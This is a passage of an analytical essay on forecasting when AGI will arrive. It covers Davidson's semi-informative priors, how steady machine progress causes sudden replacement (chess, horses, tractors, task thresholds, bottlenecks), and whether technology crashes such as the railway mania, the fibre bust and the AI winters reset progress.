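The rows are not quite comparable. The central figures for years and researcher-years start the count in 1956. For computing, Davidson averages the method above with three others that use estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution. Two of the four methods start the count only at 10²¹ operations, roughly what it would take to run a brain-sized computer for two weeks. GPT-3 had used about 300 times that amount, so by 2020 these methods had very few failures to count. With a 1956 start, the central estimates would be about 4 percent for years, 8 percent for researcher-years and 10 percent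 for computing. Much of the rise from 10 to 15 percent for computing comes from leaving out most of the failures.

One of these late-starting methods is a threshold model. It assigns an 80 percent chance that AGI requires between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, where the upper figure is an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution. Each of the twenty tenfold increases in that range gets 4 percent. By 2020, developers had passed 2.7 of them without reaching AGI. This raised the chance for the next tenfold increase from 4.0 to 4.5 percent and lowered the chance that the threshold lay in the range from 80 to 78 percent. In all of Davidson's repeated-trial models, by contrast, failures lower the chance of success on the next trial. The threshold model gives a 15 percent chance of AGI by 2036 assuming the lower spending and 29 percent assuming the higher.

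For his overall estimate, Davidson gives 30 percent weight to each definition of a trial and 10 percent to AGI being impossible, then adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI so far. The result is an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

### Whether the trials have to be real

Unlike throws of a die, each year of research builds on earlier years, so the chance of success must have been close to zero in 1957 and must have grown later. Davidson accepts this but argues that his estimates still hold.

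His main defence is that the formula doesn't need trials, because it can also be read as a belief about how much time, research or computing AGI will require in total. A weighted die and a shelf of unknown strength give identical forecasts for the same reason. Some other reasonable belief about the total might still give a very different answer for 2036.

If he keeps the chance fixed at 1 in 300 however many failures occur, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2 to 5.2 percent. He also supposes that AGI requires several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of finishing within a century at 25 percent. Early success becomes much less likely, but the estimate for 2036 rises to 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred, because the probability removed from the first decades moves to later ones.

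All these answers are within a factor of two of each other, which is a good reason not to worry much about what counts as one attempt. Davidson calls this argument inconclusive. He does not recommend his formula to anyone confident that AGI will arrive by a certain date or amount of computing, since a threshold model suits that belief better. The agreement also holds only if the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements remain. Suppose three independent ones are still missing after 64 years of work on each. Even at Laplace's generous 20 percent for each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent.

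### Objections to the inputs

The weakest input is the first-trial probability. Davidson takes it from four reference classes:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and derives anything from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50.
- Other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. If all of them had high chances, the world should expect an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade, so he caps the figure at 1 in 100.
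- Past changes that transformed work and society. Counting two of them gives a cap of 1 in 130.
- Well-known mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

Davidson has the best data for the conjectures, which he considers the least relevant class. The most relevant class is a list of successes, so he has to use judgement to correct for the missing failures. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the report, also stresses how much the result depends on this choice. Davidson's method thus leaves the reference class problem unsolved and moves it into the choice of one number. He proposed testing the method on technologies that people were predicting a century ago, but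 did not do so.

It is also hard to say what the first trial was. Nobody could have built AGI in the year after Dartmouth, so a 1 in 300 chance for that year makes little sense. The number makes more sense over longer periods, where it implies a 25 percent chance within a century of effort and an even chance within 299 years, figures that people can at least debate.

The choice of start date has a modest effect on the forecast if each year counts in proportion to technological progress. Humans could be said to have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, but technology advanced so slowly for most of that time that the whole period before 1956 is worth only 139 modern years. Including it lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2 percent to 3.1 percent. Counting every year equally would lower it to 0.22 percent.

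The most serious objection is that the person in isolation never learns what AI systems can do. Davidson left this evidence out to see what the rest supports, and he offers the result as a starting point. In 2021, he thought the missing evidence should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, because existing systems were so far from it. He noted that experts in surveys gave higher probabilities than he did for later decades.

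The gap has since widened. Davidson's central estimate gives only a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2100, and Epoch AI's summary puts the date with even odds after that year. The forecasts that Sarma and colleagues collected in early 2026, when they still treated AGI as a future event, centre on dates between the 2030s and 2047. Different definitions explain part of this gap, but the 2026 forecasters also used evidence about capabilities and investment that Davidson had excluded.

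By comparison, the number of failures has hardly changed. Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his 8 percent estimate for AGI by 2036 should fall to 4.6 percent. Most of that drop comes from having fewer years left before 2036, rather than from five more years without AGI. If each calendar year counts as one trial, the chance by 2036 falls from 4.2 to 2.9 percent because only 11 years remain, but the chance over the 16 years from the end of 2025 is still 4.2 percent.

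## How steady progress can produce a sudden change

Davidson's isolated forecaster never learned how close existing systems had come to AGI. Knowing that would help, but someone who can measure a machine's progress may still misjudge when that progress will matter. A machine can improve at a steady rate for decades with little effect on the people who do the same work, and then replace most of them in a much shorter time.

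Steady progress can produce a sudden change when a machine overtakes a competitor that isn't improving, when its cost falls below a rival's, or when improvements start to drive further improvement. Each case involves a threshold, but only the last, a feedback loop, creates a tipping point.

### Overtaking a fixed competitor

Chess is the clearest example, because the Elo rating system links a gap in skill to the results it should produce:

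expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a win. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year and its human opponent's rating stays the same.

| Time | Program's lead in points | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years before equality | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 years before | −500 | 5% |
| 5 years before | −250 | 19% |
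| Equality | 0 | 50% |
| 5 years after | +250 | 81% |
| 10 years after | +500 | 95% |

The program gains 500 points every decade. In the decade that ends ten years before equality, its expected score rises by only 5 percentage points. In the decade centred on equality, it rises by 62. The note *step changes from steady progress* describes how people who have watched the machine approach slowly can mistake this for a sign that it is still far behind, and assume it will take as long to catch up as it took to get this close.

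The program gains the usual 50 points in the year it draws level with the human. The sudden change is only in how the two compare, so the results would never change if the human also gained 50 points a year.

### A cost that falls below a rival's

When two products do the same job, a difference of a few cents can decide the whole purchase. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of a farmer who owns one horse and one tractor, has three acres to plough every day, and sells haulage with the spare capacity. The horse can plough one acre a day or do five ton-miles of haulage (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). The tractor can plough five acres a day or do 50 ton-miles.

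If the horse ploughs one acre, it frees a fifth of the tractor's day, enough for 10 ton-miles of haulage. The horse is therefore worth whatever that haulage earns. Suppose haulage pays 10 cents a ton-mile and the horse costs 75 cents a day to keep. The horse brings in a dollar a day, so the farmer keeps it. If the haulage rate then falls by a cent a year, the horse brings in 80 cents a day after two years and 70 cents after three. At that point the farmer gets rid of the horse, even though it ploughs as well as before.

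This threshold works in both directions. If haulage went back to 10 cents, the farmer would want a horse again, and could get one as long as somebody still bred horses.

### Feedback past a critical value

Suppose that each improvement in a technology leads, on average, to r further improvements. If r is 0.5, then 100 improvements lead to 50 more, then 25, and so on, for a total of 200. At 0.9 the total is 1,000, and at 0.99 it is 10,000. Once r reaches 1, the total has no limit. A rise in r from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore turns a large but finite effect into growth that sustains itself.

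Feedback below the critical value is common and much less dramatic. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001) estimates how tractors and farm size affected each other on American farms from 1920 to 1959. A 10 percent increase in cropland per farm raised the odds that a farm had a tractor by about 8 percent, and a 10 percent increase in those odds raised cropland per farm by about 2.4 percent. Multiplying the two effects gives an r of about 0.19. Feedback of that strength adds roughly a quarter to the initial change and then dies out, so although the tractor transformed farming, this loop did not make it a tipping point.

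AI research could be different if AI systems did the research that improves them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that such a loop would need. Gains in efficiency let the same hardware run more automated researchers, and gains in capability let those researchers do more kinds of tasks. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, which can't produce exponential growth in this type of growth model.

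### Horses, chess and Anthropic

Andy Jones was among the first researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Horses*, a five-minute talk he published in December 2025, Jones uses three cases to argue that steady progress can end in sudden replacement.

- **Horses.** Engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for 200 years from 1700. For the first 120 of those years, horses were unaffected. Then 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.
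- **Chess.** Programs gained 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90 percent.
- **His own work.** In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. Claude began to answer some of them that December. Six months later, 80 percent of the questions he used to get had gone, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month.

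He writes, "Progress in engines was steady. Equivalence to horses was sudden." By his count, replacement took decades for horses, years for chess masters and six months for him. He hopes people will get the two decades horses had, but expects much less time.

His figures for horses are the easiest to check. USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table in the 1959 farm census, gives these counts for farms in the 48 contiguous states.

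| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Compared with 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 | −83% |
| 1880 | 12.2 | −52% |
| 1920 | 25.2 | |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −45% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −70% |
| 1959 | 2.9 | −88% |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number fell by 60 percent, not 90. Jones also says there were 25 million horses in 1920, but that figure includes mules. USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* gives 19.8 million for horses alone, and their number also fell by 60 percent from 1930 to 1950. Animals in towns and mines do not explain the difference. Olmstead and Rhode cite an estimate that only 380,000 horses remained off farms by 1925, down from 2.1 million in 1920.

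The fall did speed up. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports declines of 44 percent from 1920 to 1940, 46 percent in the next decade and 57 percent in the eight years after that, or about 3, 6 and 10 percent a year. But the combined loss of nearly 90 percent took almost four decades, about twice as long as Jones says.

Jones's dates for the quiet period don't fit either. The first 120 years after 1700 end in 1820, but American horse numbers kept rising for another century, partly because engines created work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the daily coaches on that route from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because goods and passengers had to get to and from the stations. For much of the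 quiet period, engines both competed with horses and created work for them, so the weakness of early engines doesn't fully explain the calm. Whether workers resemble horses in this respect is a separate question.

The chess figures are inconsistent. A gain of 50 points a year adds up to 500 points in ten years, enough to cut an opponent's expected score from 81 percent to 19 percent. Cutting it from 90 percent to 10 percent takes about 763 points, or 15 years. A grandmaster who scored 90 percent in 2000 would still have scored 34 percent in 2010. Jones also refers to games won, not expected score, and because some games are drawn, winning 90 percent of them requires an even larger rating gap. The starting date is doubtful too, since a program had already overtaken the world's best player in 1997. That was one exceptional machine, however, and Jones may have meant ordinary computers.

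Nobody outside Anthropic can check his account of his own work. The account is also a weak example because the steady quantity he plots for AI is spending on data centres, whereas in the other two cases he tracks how good the machines were. Without a measure of how good the AI was, his experience shows a fast replacement but not that it followed from steady gains in ability. Claude was also unusually easy to adopt at Anthropic, since the staff there made it.

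His general claim still holds with longer time spans. Horse numbers rose for generations while engines improved, then fell by 88 percent within 39 years. A chess program that improves at a constant rate goes from usually losing to usually winning in a small part of its history. Neither case shows how long the change will take for other kinds of work.

### Many tasks, many thresholds

Crossing one threshold produces one jump, but most jobs and industries consist of many tasks, each with its own threshold. Suppose an industry has 100 equal tasks, and a machine takes over each one completely on the day it becomes good enough. If the machine reaches the 100 thresholds at even intervals over five years, it takes over 20 tasks a year and has half the industry's work after two and a half years. If it reaches them over 50 years, it takes over two tasks a year and has half the work after 25 years.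 Each task switches to the machine just as abruptly in both cases, but in the slower case the total rises almost smoothly.

The spread in years depends on how much the tasks differ and how fast the machine improves. If progress became ten times faster, the 50-year transition would also take five years. Even during a slow transition, the industry would change suddenly if 60 of the thresholds fell within the same two years.

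Tractors had to cross many thresholds. Olmstead and Rhode describe how early models could plough but couldn't cultivate a field with a crop growing in it. A general-purpose design of 1924 could, and it could also drive the machinery it towed. Rubber tyres, which one maker introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Until the early 1940s most farms still needed horses for some tasks, and in 1940 about four fifths of the farms with tractors also kept horses or mules. Olmstead and Rhode criticise historians who looked for the one farm size at which a tractor became worth buying, because farmers combined tractors of several sizes with animal teams of several sizes, which created many break-even points.

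*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how AI's thresholds are spread. It distinguishes a crashing wave, in which AI quickly goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at a narrow group of tasks, from a rising tide, in which AI gradually improves at nearly everything. The researchers had 41 language models attempt examples of more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of what workers do, and asked people with experience of the work whether a manager would accept each answer without edits.

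Raters judged 60 percent of the answers acceptable. The success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the success rate of the leading models rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the tide is the better description. They contrast this with results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, where success dropped steeply as coding and research tasks got longer.

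The sample somewhat favours AI because it includes only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would cut the time required by at least 10 percent, which excludes purely physical work. This selection should affect the level of success more than its slope.

Even if success rates rise slowly, AI can reach the thresholds for different tasks within a short period. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which makes it ten times longer in nine months. If every employer handed over a task once AI succeeded 90 percent of the time, one-hour and ten-hour tasks would be handed over only nine months apart. Workers would have had years of warning as the success rate climbed, but much of the handover could still come at once.

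Employers tolerate different failure rates, which would spread the change out more. By the same estimates, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so an employer who accepts one failure in five would switch about five years before one who accepts one in twenty. An employer who accepts only one in a hundred would wait roughly another five to seven years. Mertens and colleagues treat a continuation of the recent pace as the fast end of what is likely, so the real gaps may be longer.

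### The steps that stay slow

Tasks also depend on one another. If a project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days of the work instant, the other 10 days remain, so the project goes ten times faster and no more. In general,

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work that stays slow.

The parts of a job that remain slow limit the early gains from speeding up the rest. Making half the work instant only doubles the overall speed, and making 90 percent of it ten times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 5.3.

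Under the same formula, most of the acceleration comes at the end. Suppose the slow share starts at 10 percent and shrinks by one percentage point a year. The speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 times in five years, to 50 times in three more, and to 100 times one year later. So bottlenecks can delay a sudden change without preventing it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more general version for research. With unlimited computing power, the most research an economy can do is

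L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where L is the amount of human research labour and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The last term, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and bottlenecks require it to be below 1. When α is 90 percent and σ is zero, so that nothing can make up for a missing step, the ceiling is ten times L. If σ is one half, it is a hundred times L. The familiar tenfold limit is thus the strictest case, and researchers who can work around a slow step have more room.

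Economists disagree about whether such bottlenecks rule out explosive growth. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti show that automation produces explosive growth only if every weak link in production disappears. The 2026 paper expects the last weak link to be human checking of AI's work, and argues that even 1 percent of essential oversight would prevent unlimited growth. By the simple formula, however, 1 percent still allows a hundredfold speed-up, which would be a sudden change if it came quickly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

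The crux is therefore how fast the human share shrinks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a reason it could shrink slowly. AI learns tasks from data, and people have to do a new task for a while before the data exist. In that model, automation can be slow, and people keep a long tail of tasks even in the long run. But if new tasks appear slowly and resemble old ones, AI can learn them from existing data, and people lose them quickly too.

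### Quick decisions, slow replacement

Even after a machine becomes the better choice, people may take decades to replace what they already have. This delay is one of the main arguments for treating AI as a normal technology, and American farms show how it happens.

Olmstead and Rhode compared the power farmers were adding with the power they already had. By the mid-1920s, horses and mules made up only 15 to 30 percent of new capacity, except in the worst years of the Depression. But tractors supplied only 40 percent of all farm power in 1930, and their share rose to 65 percent in 1940 and 88 percent in 1950. A farmer with a healthy young horse had little reason to get rid of it, and the average age of the animals rose from about nine years in 1923 to more than twelve in 1935.

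Falling horse and feed prices slowed the change further. As tractors spread, demand for horses fell, and by 1925 a grown horse cost less than half what it had in 1915, after adjusting for inflation. Tractors also freed land that had grown feed, which helped lower feed prices. The spread of tractors thus made horses more competitive for a time, the opposite of the self-reinforcing feedback that produces a tipping point. In the southern states around Tennessee and Alabama, horse prices halved between 1920 and 1925, although only 1.3 percent of farms there had a tractor. Csorba found that work animals were still concentrated in the South in 1958, where labour was cheap and many cotton and tobacco farms were too small to justify a tractor.

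In 1925 the census counted 22 million horses and mules on farms, only 12 percent below the peak, but breeders had already cut back much more sharply. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks had typically fallen by more than two thirds in ten years, and by the mid-1920s the Department of Agriculture was warning of a shortage of work animals.

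## What resets and what carries over in technology booms

By 1925 the number of horses on American farms had fallen only a little, but breeding had already collapsed. Different measures of a technology boom can also move separately. Share prices and funding may fall back to where they started while the track, cable and knowledge that the money paid for stay in use. An investor can treat this history as a series of repeated cycles, but for someone forecasting what the technology will be able to do, it is cumulative. The forecaster therefore has to first identify the quantity that drives the outcome.

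### Installation, crash and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez gave the best-known account of how booms and lasting change fit together. Her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* describes a sequence that every technological revolution goes through:

1. **Installation.** Investors back many competing ventures and pay for new infrastructure ahead of demand. Prices rise until they have little to do with what the ventures earn.
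2. **Turning point.** Prices crash, a recession usually follows, and governments write new rules.
3. **Deployment.** Established companies take over from speculators and spread the technology through the rest of the economy.

Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, counts five technological revolutions: the industrial revolution from the 1770s; steam and railways from the 1830s; steel and electricity from the 1870s; oil, cars and mass production from the 1910s; and information technology from the 1970s. Each produced something the next one built on. Bessemer steel, for example, replaced brittle iron halfway through the railway age and then became the basis of the next one. Finance goes through the same sequence in each revolution, but starts from a different level of technology.

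Perez places AI within the fifth revolution rather than counting it as a sixth, because it depends on the internet and powerful microprocessors. Plastics similarly arrived midway through the age of mass production.

Her model predicts dates poorly. It rests on five cases, and the fifth has not followed the expected timing. Her book treated the dot-com crash as the turning point, but Stratechery reports that by 2019 she had added the 2008 financial crisis and was still waiting for the golden age. Wladawsky-Berger (2024), who has known her since 2005, repeatedly asked her when deployment would begin, and she kept answering that the necessary correction had not yet happened. If two crashes did not bring about deployment, a third would not prove that it was about to start. The claim that infrastructure outlasts the crash is easier to check than the model's timing.

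### Railway shares and railway track

British railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, according to the history site *Railway Mania*. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, reports that the best-known share index then fell from 167.9 to 60.5 by the end of 1849. That 64 percent drop more than cancelled the rise. His figures for the railways themselves are very different. The last column is the product of the two before it.

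| Year | Miles in service | Revenue per mile | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 2,240 | £3,280 | £7.3 million |
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £8.8 million |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £11.3 million |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £2,100 | £12.6 million |
| 1851 | 6,890 | £2,220 | £15.3 million |

The network tripled and its revenue doubled, but shareholders lost most of their money. Promoters had promised lines that would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, or 10 percent of the construction cost, before expenses. The new lines cost 50 to 100 percent more than promised and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year, or 2.5 to 5 percent of what they cost to build.

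Funding and public interest fell with share prices. By the early 1850s investors had almost stopped putting new capital into railways. In the autumn of 1845 Britain had more than two dozen railway periodicals, two of them daily, but by mid-1846 only a few were left.

Some of what the boom left behind was of little use. Odlyzko (2016) cites Mark Casson's estimate that Britain's network of about 20,000 miles in 1914 had 50 percent more track than it needed. Companies never built about a third of the mileage that Parliament had authorised, according to *Railway Mania (1840s Britain)*.

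Investors in the 1840s could also take reassurance from a speculative railway boom in the 1830s. It had ended well for shareholders, although the critic Richard Cort had insisted in pamphlets that the companies were failures propped up by false accounts. Odlyzko argues that this success strongly influenced attitudes in the next boom. But the earlier lines were still there, so promoters had to build elsewhere, and the new lines earned much less per mile. The most promising routes had probably been built first. If so, investors were relying on the record of an earlier boom while good routes were running out.

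Funding did come back in other industries, such as railroads. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* reports that American companies laid more than 30,000 miles of track between the Civil War and the crash of 1873. Construction then fell by 80 percent and 89 railways went bankrupt, but companies laid another 74,000 miles in the 1880s.

### Idle fibre

In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq share index fell 78 percent, from 5,048 in March 2000 to 1,114 in October 2002, returning to about its 1996 level. During the boom, telecommunications companies had laid optical fibre for internet traffic that many of them believed was doubling every three months.

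Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, shows that traffic was doubling about once a year. He adds that companies then made a second mistake by applying the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997 the internet accounted for only 10 percent of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks. Private data lines accounted for 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent a year, and voice calls accounted for the other 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent. Over four years, total demand would therefore multiply by

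0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.

Demand grew about fourfold in the four years to the end of 2001. Over the same period, the companies increased the length of fibre fivefold, and better equipment sent 100 times as much data down each strand, so capacity grew about 500-fold.

The Deseret News article *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in June 2001 that the price of a ten-year contract for one type of line had fallen from $12 million to $1.8 million in two years. According to NYU Stern, by 2002 network builders had spent about $30 billion on 90 million miles of fibre, most of which was unused, and several builders were in bankruptcy.

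The fibre was still in the ground. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* describes how surviving carriers put idle strands into service for a fraction of the cost of burying new cable. Cheap bandwidth then helped make cloud computing a workable business.

Most of the 500-fold growth in capacity came from better equipment, which also helped to ruin the companies that owned the fibre. As these improvements accumulated, everyone's cables came to carry 100 times as much, which helped push prices down. Firms that had borrowed on the basis of 1999 prices could not repay their debts.

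### The two AI winters

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, count two "AI winters", periods when interest in the field receded. The first followed a wave of enthusiasm that began in the 1950s, and the second followed another wave in the 1980s.

The AI winter of the 1970s began because researchers had not delivered what they promised. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and funders withdrew. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill argued in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, a review for Britain's Science Research Council, that methods which solved small puzzles failed on real problems because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. Britain then ended support for AI research at all but a few universities.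 Congress was pressing the US defence research agency to fund work with a direct military use, and the agency also cut its AI funding.

Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from interviews with specialists. Companies also sold Lisp machines, computers designed to run the main programming language of AI research. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same software for less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Expert systems were expensive to maintain because a new rule could conflict with old ones. The US defence agency cut its AI budget again. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build computers for AI, ended in the early 1990s without reaching its main goals. Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Some researchers stopped calling their work "artificial intelligence"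 because the term put funders off.

Both winters therefore reset funding, firms and reputation, but methods lasted better. During the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, which used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics, and it became a model for the commercial systems of the next decade. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published a paper on backpropagation, a way to adjust the connections in a neural network after each error. The procedure remained just as useful after the Lisp machine market collapsed a year later.

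Some capabilities also kept improving. The ratings of the best chess programs, which Russell and Norvig used to predict Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, rose through both AI winters.

Data also accumulated, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM began to train translation programs on the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Machine translation had lost its funding in 1966, but the parliament continued to record its debates, and those records later helped the field recover.

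Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton combined the same pieces in 2012, when they won an image recognition contest with a neural network. They trained it by backpropagation on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics chips made for video games.

### Computing power through the winters

Training compute is the total number of calculations a developer uses to create an AI system, and Davidson counts it in one of his definitions of a trial. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that the training compute of notable systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of the largest models grew by a factor of four to five each year.

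The slower rate gives twelve doublings, or growth of about 4,000-fold, over the 20 years from 1973 to 1993, which include most of both winters. Data from before 2010 are sparse, so the trend is not a reliable year-by-year record of what AI laboratories used. But it matches the steady improvement of computer chips, which certainly continued throughout the period.

Computers improved because banks, offices, armies and later video game players bought them. AI researchers were minor customers, so cuts to their budgets during an AI winter had almost no effect on the computer industry, and their most important input could keep improving.

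The faster growth since 2010 has a different source. Over fourteen years, doubling every 20 months would have multiplied training compute by about 340, while quadrupling every year multiplies it by about 270 million. Better chips explain only a small part of the difference, and much of the rest comes from companies spending more on each training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the most expensive runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

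Some people expect the overall trend to survive any setback. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology levels off but a steeper successor takes over, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Computing has passed from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, but these transitions don't guarantee that the next successor will come in time, or that anyone will have the money to build it.

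### The argument that AI is another bubble

Floridi (2024), in *Why the AI Hype is Another Tech Bubble*, compares enthusiasm for AI with five earlier bubbles, including those in dot-com companies, telecommunications and cryptocurrencies. He finds the same features in the AI boom: prices far above what earnings justify, new and flawed ways of valuing companies, small investors afraid of missing out, gaps in regulation and heavy media coverage. He warns that the end of the bubble could bring another AI winter.

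In *The AI “New Era” Illusion*, Satell (2026) makes a similar argument from more recent figures. He puts AI investment in 2026 at more than $1 trillion, most of it for data centres, and cites the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the boom is already bigger than the dot-com boom and approaching the scale of the railway boom. Satell expects it to end in a bust.

The argument has three premises:

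- Spending and share prices have run ahead of what AI earns.
- Booms of this kind end in a crash.
- A crash will stop or reverse the progress of AI.

There is good evidence for the gap between spending and revenue. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to spend $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is nearly seven times the combined annual revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is about $105 billion. OpenAI accounts for more than $40 billion of this (The Business Times, August 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*) and Anthropic for more than $65 billion, though the Anthropic figure rests on one unnamed source (Reuters, August 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source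 says*).

That ratio overstates the gap. Other companies also earn money from AI, data centres do other work too, and their owners expect to use them for years. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*, written in early 2025, cited figures such as OpenAI's expected 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion to argue that this boom has firmer foundations than the dot-com boom, because customers were already paying and suppliers could not meet demand. Sales have grown very quickly since then, which supports that argument. But investors can still lose money if they expected even more revenue. British railways also had paying customers, and their total revenue doubled between 1844 and 1851.

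The centre also emphasises that, according to an OpenAI executive, the price of using AI models had fallen by 99 percent in 18 months. Lower prices should help AI to spread. The fibre boom is a discouraging precedent for investors, because rapid technical improvement helped make its prices collapse.

Satell also doubts that the revenue will keep coming. He cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by only 0.66 percent over ten years, and notes that business investment in computers grew by more than 20 percent a year in the 1970s and 1980s while productivity growth slowed. If AI pays off as slowly as computers did, many of today's investors will lose money. But computers improved greatly in those decades, so a slow payoff is weak evidence about how capable AI will become.

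Floridi's comparison gives weaker support to the claim that such booms end in a crash. All five of his cases are bubbles that burst, so the 100 percent crash rate results from how he chose them. A fair reference class would also include technologies that attracted wild enthusiasm and kept their value. The dot-com and telecommunications bubbles also burst together, partly for the same reasons, so they are hardly independent cases.

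A crash is still quite likely, because companies are again building expensive infrastructure on the assumption that demand will grow very fast. Even Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI, believes that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money", though he also believes that AI will transform the economy (London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, *AI's double bubble trouble*). Nobody can reliably predict when the crash will come. Duarte (2024), in *As the AI Bubble Deflates*, saw growing signs that the bubble was starting to leak two years before spending reached its present level.

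The third premise has the least support from history. Railway mileage, fibre and AI methods all survived their crashes, and a fall in OpenAI's valuation would not reduce what its existing models can do. DirectIndustry (2024) discusses Floridi's paper alongside Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate its long-term effects. Under that law, people who expect a transformation over the next thirty years can be right even if investors are wrong about the next three.

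The conclusion requires both a crash and a lasting halt in AI progress. Someone who is 80 percent sure of a crash, and thinks a crash has a 15 percent chance of stopping AI progress for a decade, should put the chance of both at 12 percent.

### What a crash could do to the cumulative quantity

The 15 percent in that example may be too low, because AI now depends on its own funding much more than it did in 1973 or 1987. If training compute grows fourfold a year and the cost of the largest runs grows 2.4 times a year, then everything except higher spending contributes growth of about 1.7 times a year (4 divided by 2.4). If a crash stopped budgets from growing, the next tenfold increase in training compute would take about four and a half years instead of 20 months. If the budget for the largest run fell by 90 percent, developers would need the same four and a half years to return to their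 earlier scale.

That would be a long delay but not a reset. The estimate may also be optimistic, because better chips cost money to develop and AI companies are now among the chip industry's main customers. A deep crash could therefore slow chip improvement, which the earlier winters never did.

Physical leftovers would also lose value sooner. Railway track and buried fibre last for decades, while cloud companies usually write off their servers over about six years. If demand took ten years to recover, as it might after a severe crash, much of the hardware would be obsolete, but the buildings and power connections would still be useful. In a shorter slump, new owners could buy the chips cheaply, as carriers did with fibre, and researchers who can't afford large experiments today might be able to run them.

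Knowledge is harder to lose, but less of it is public than in the 1980s, because the leading AI companies now keep many of their methods secret. If one of them went bankrupt, some of that knowledge could disappear, though most would probably move with the staff. Cory Doctorow, in American Libraries' *What kind of bubble is AI?*, divides technology bubbles into those that leave something behind and those that leave nothing. He calls AI a bubble full of fraud, but he expects it to leave many more people who can handle large amounts of data.

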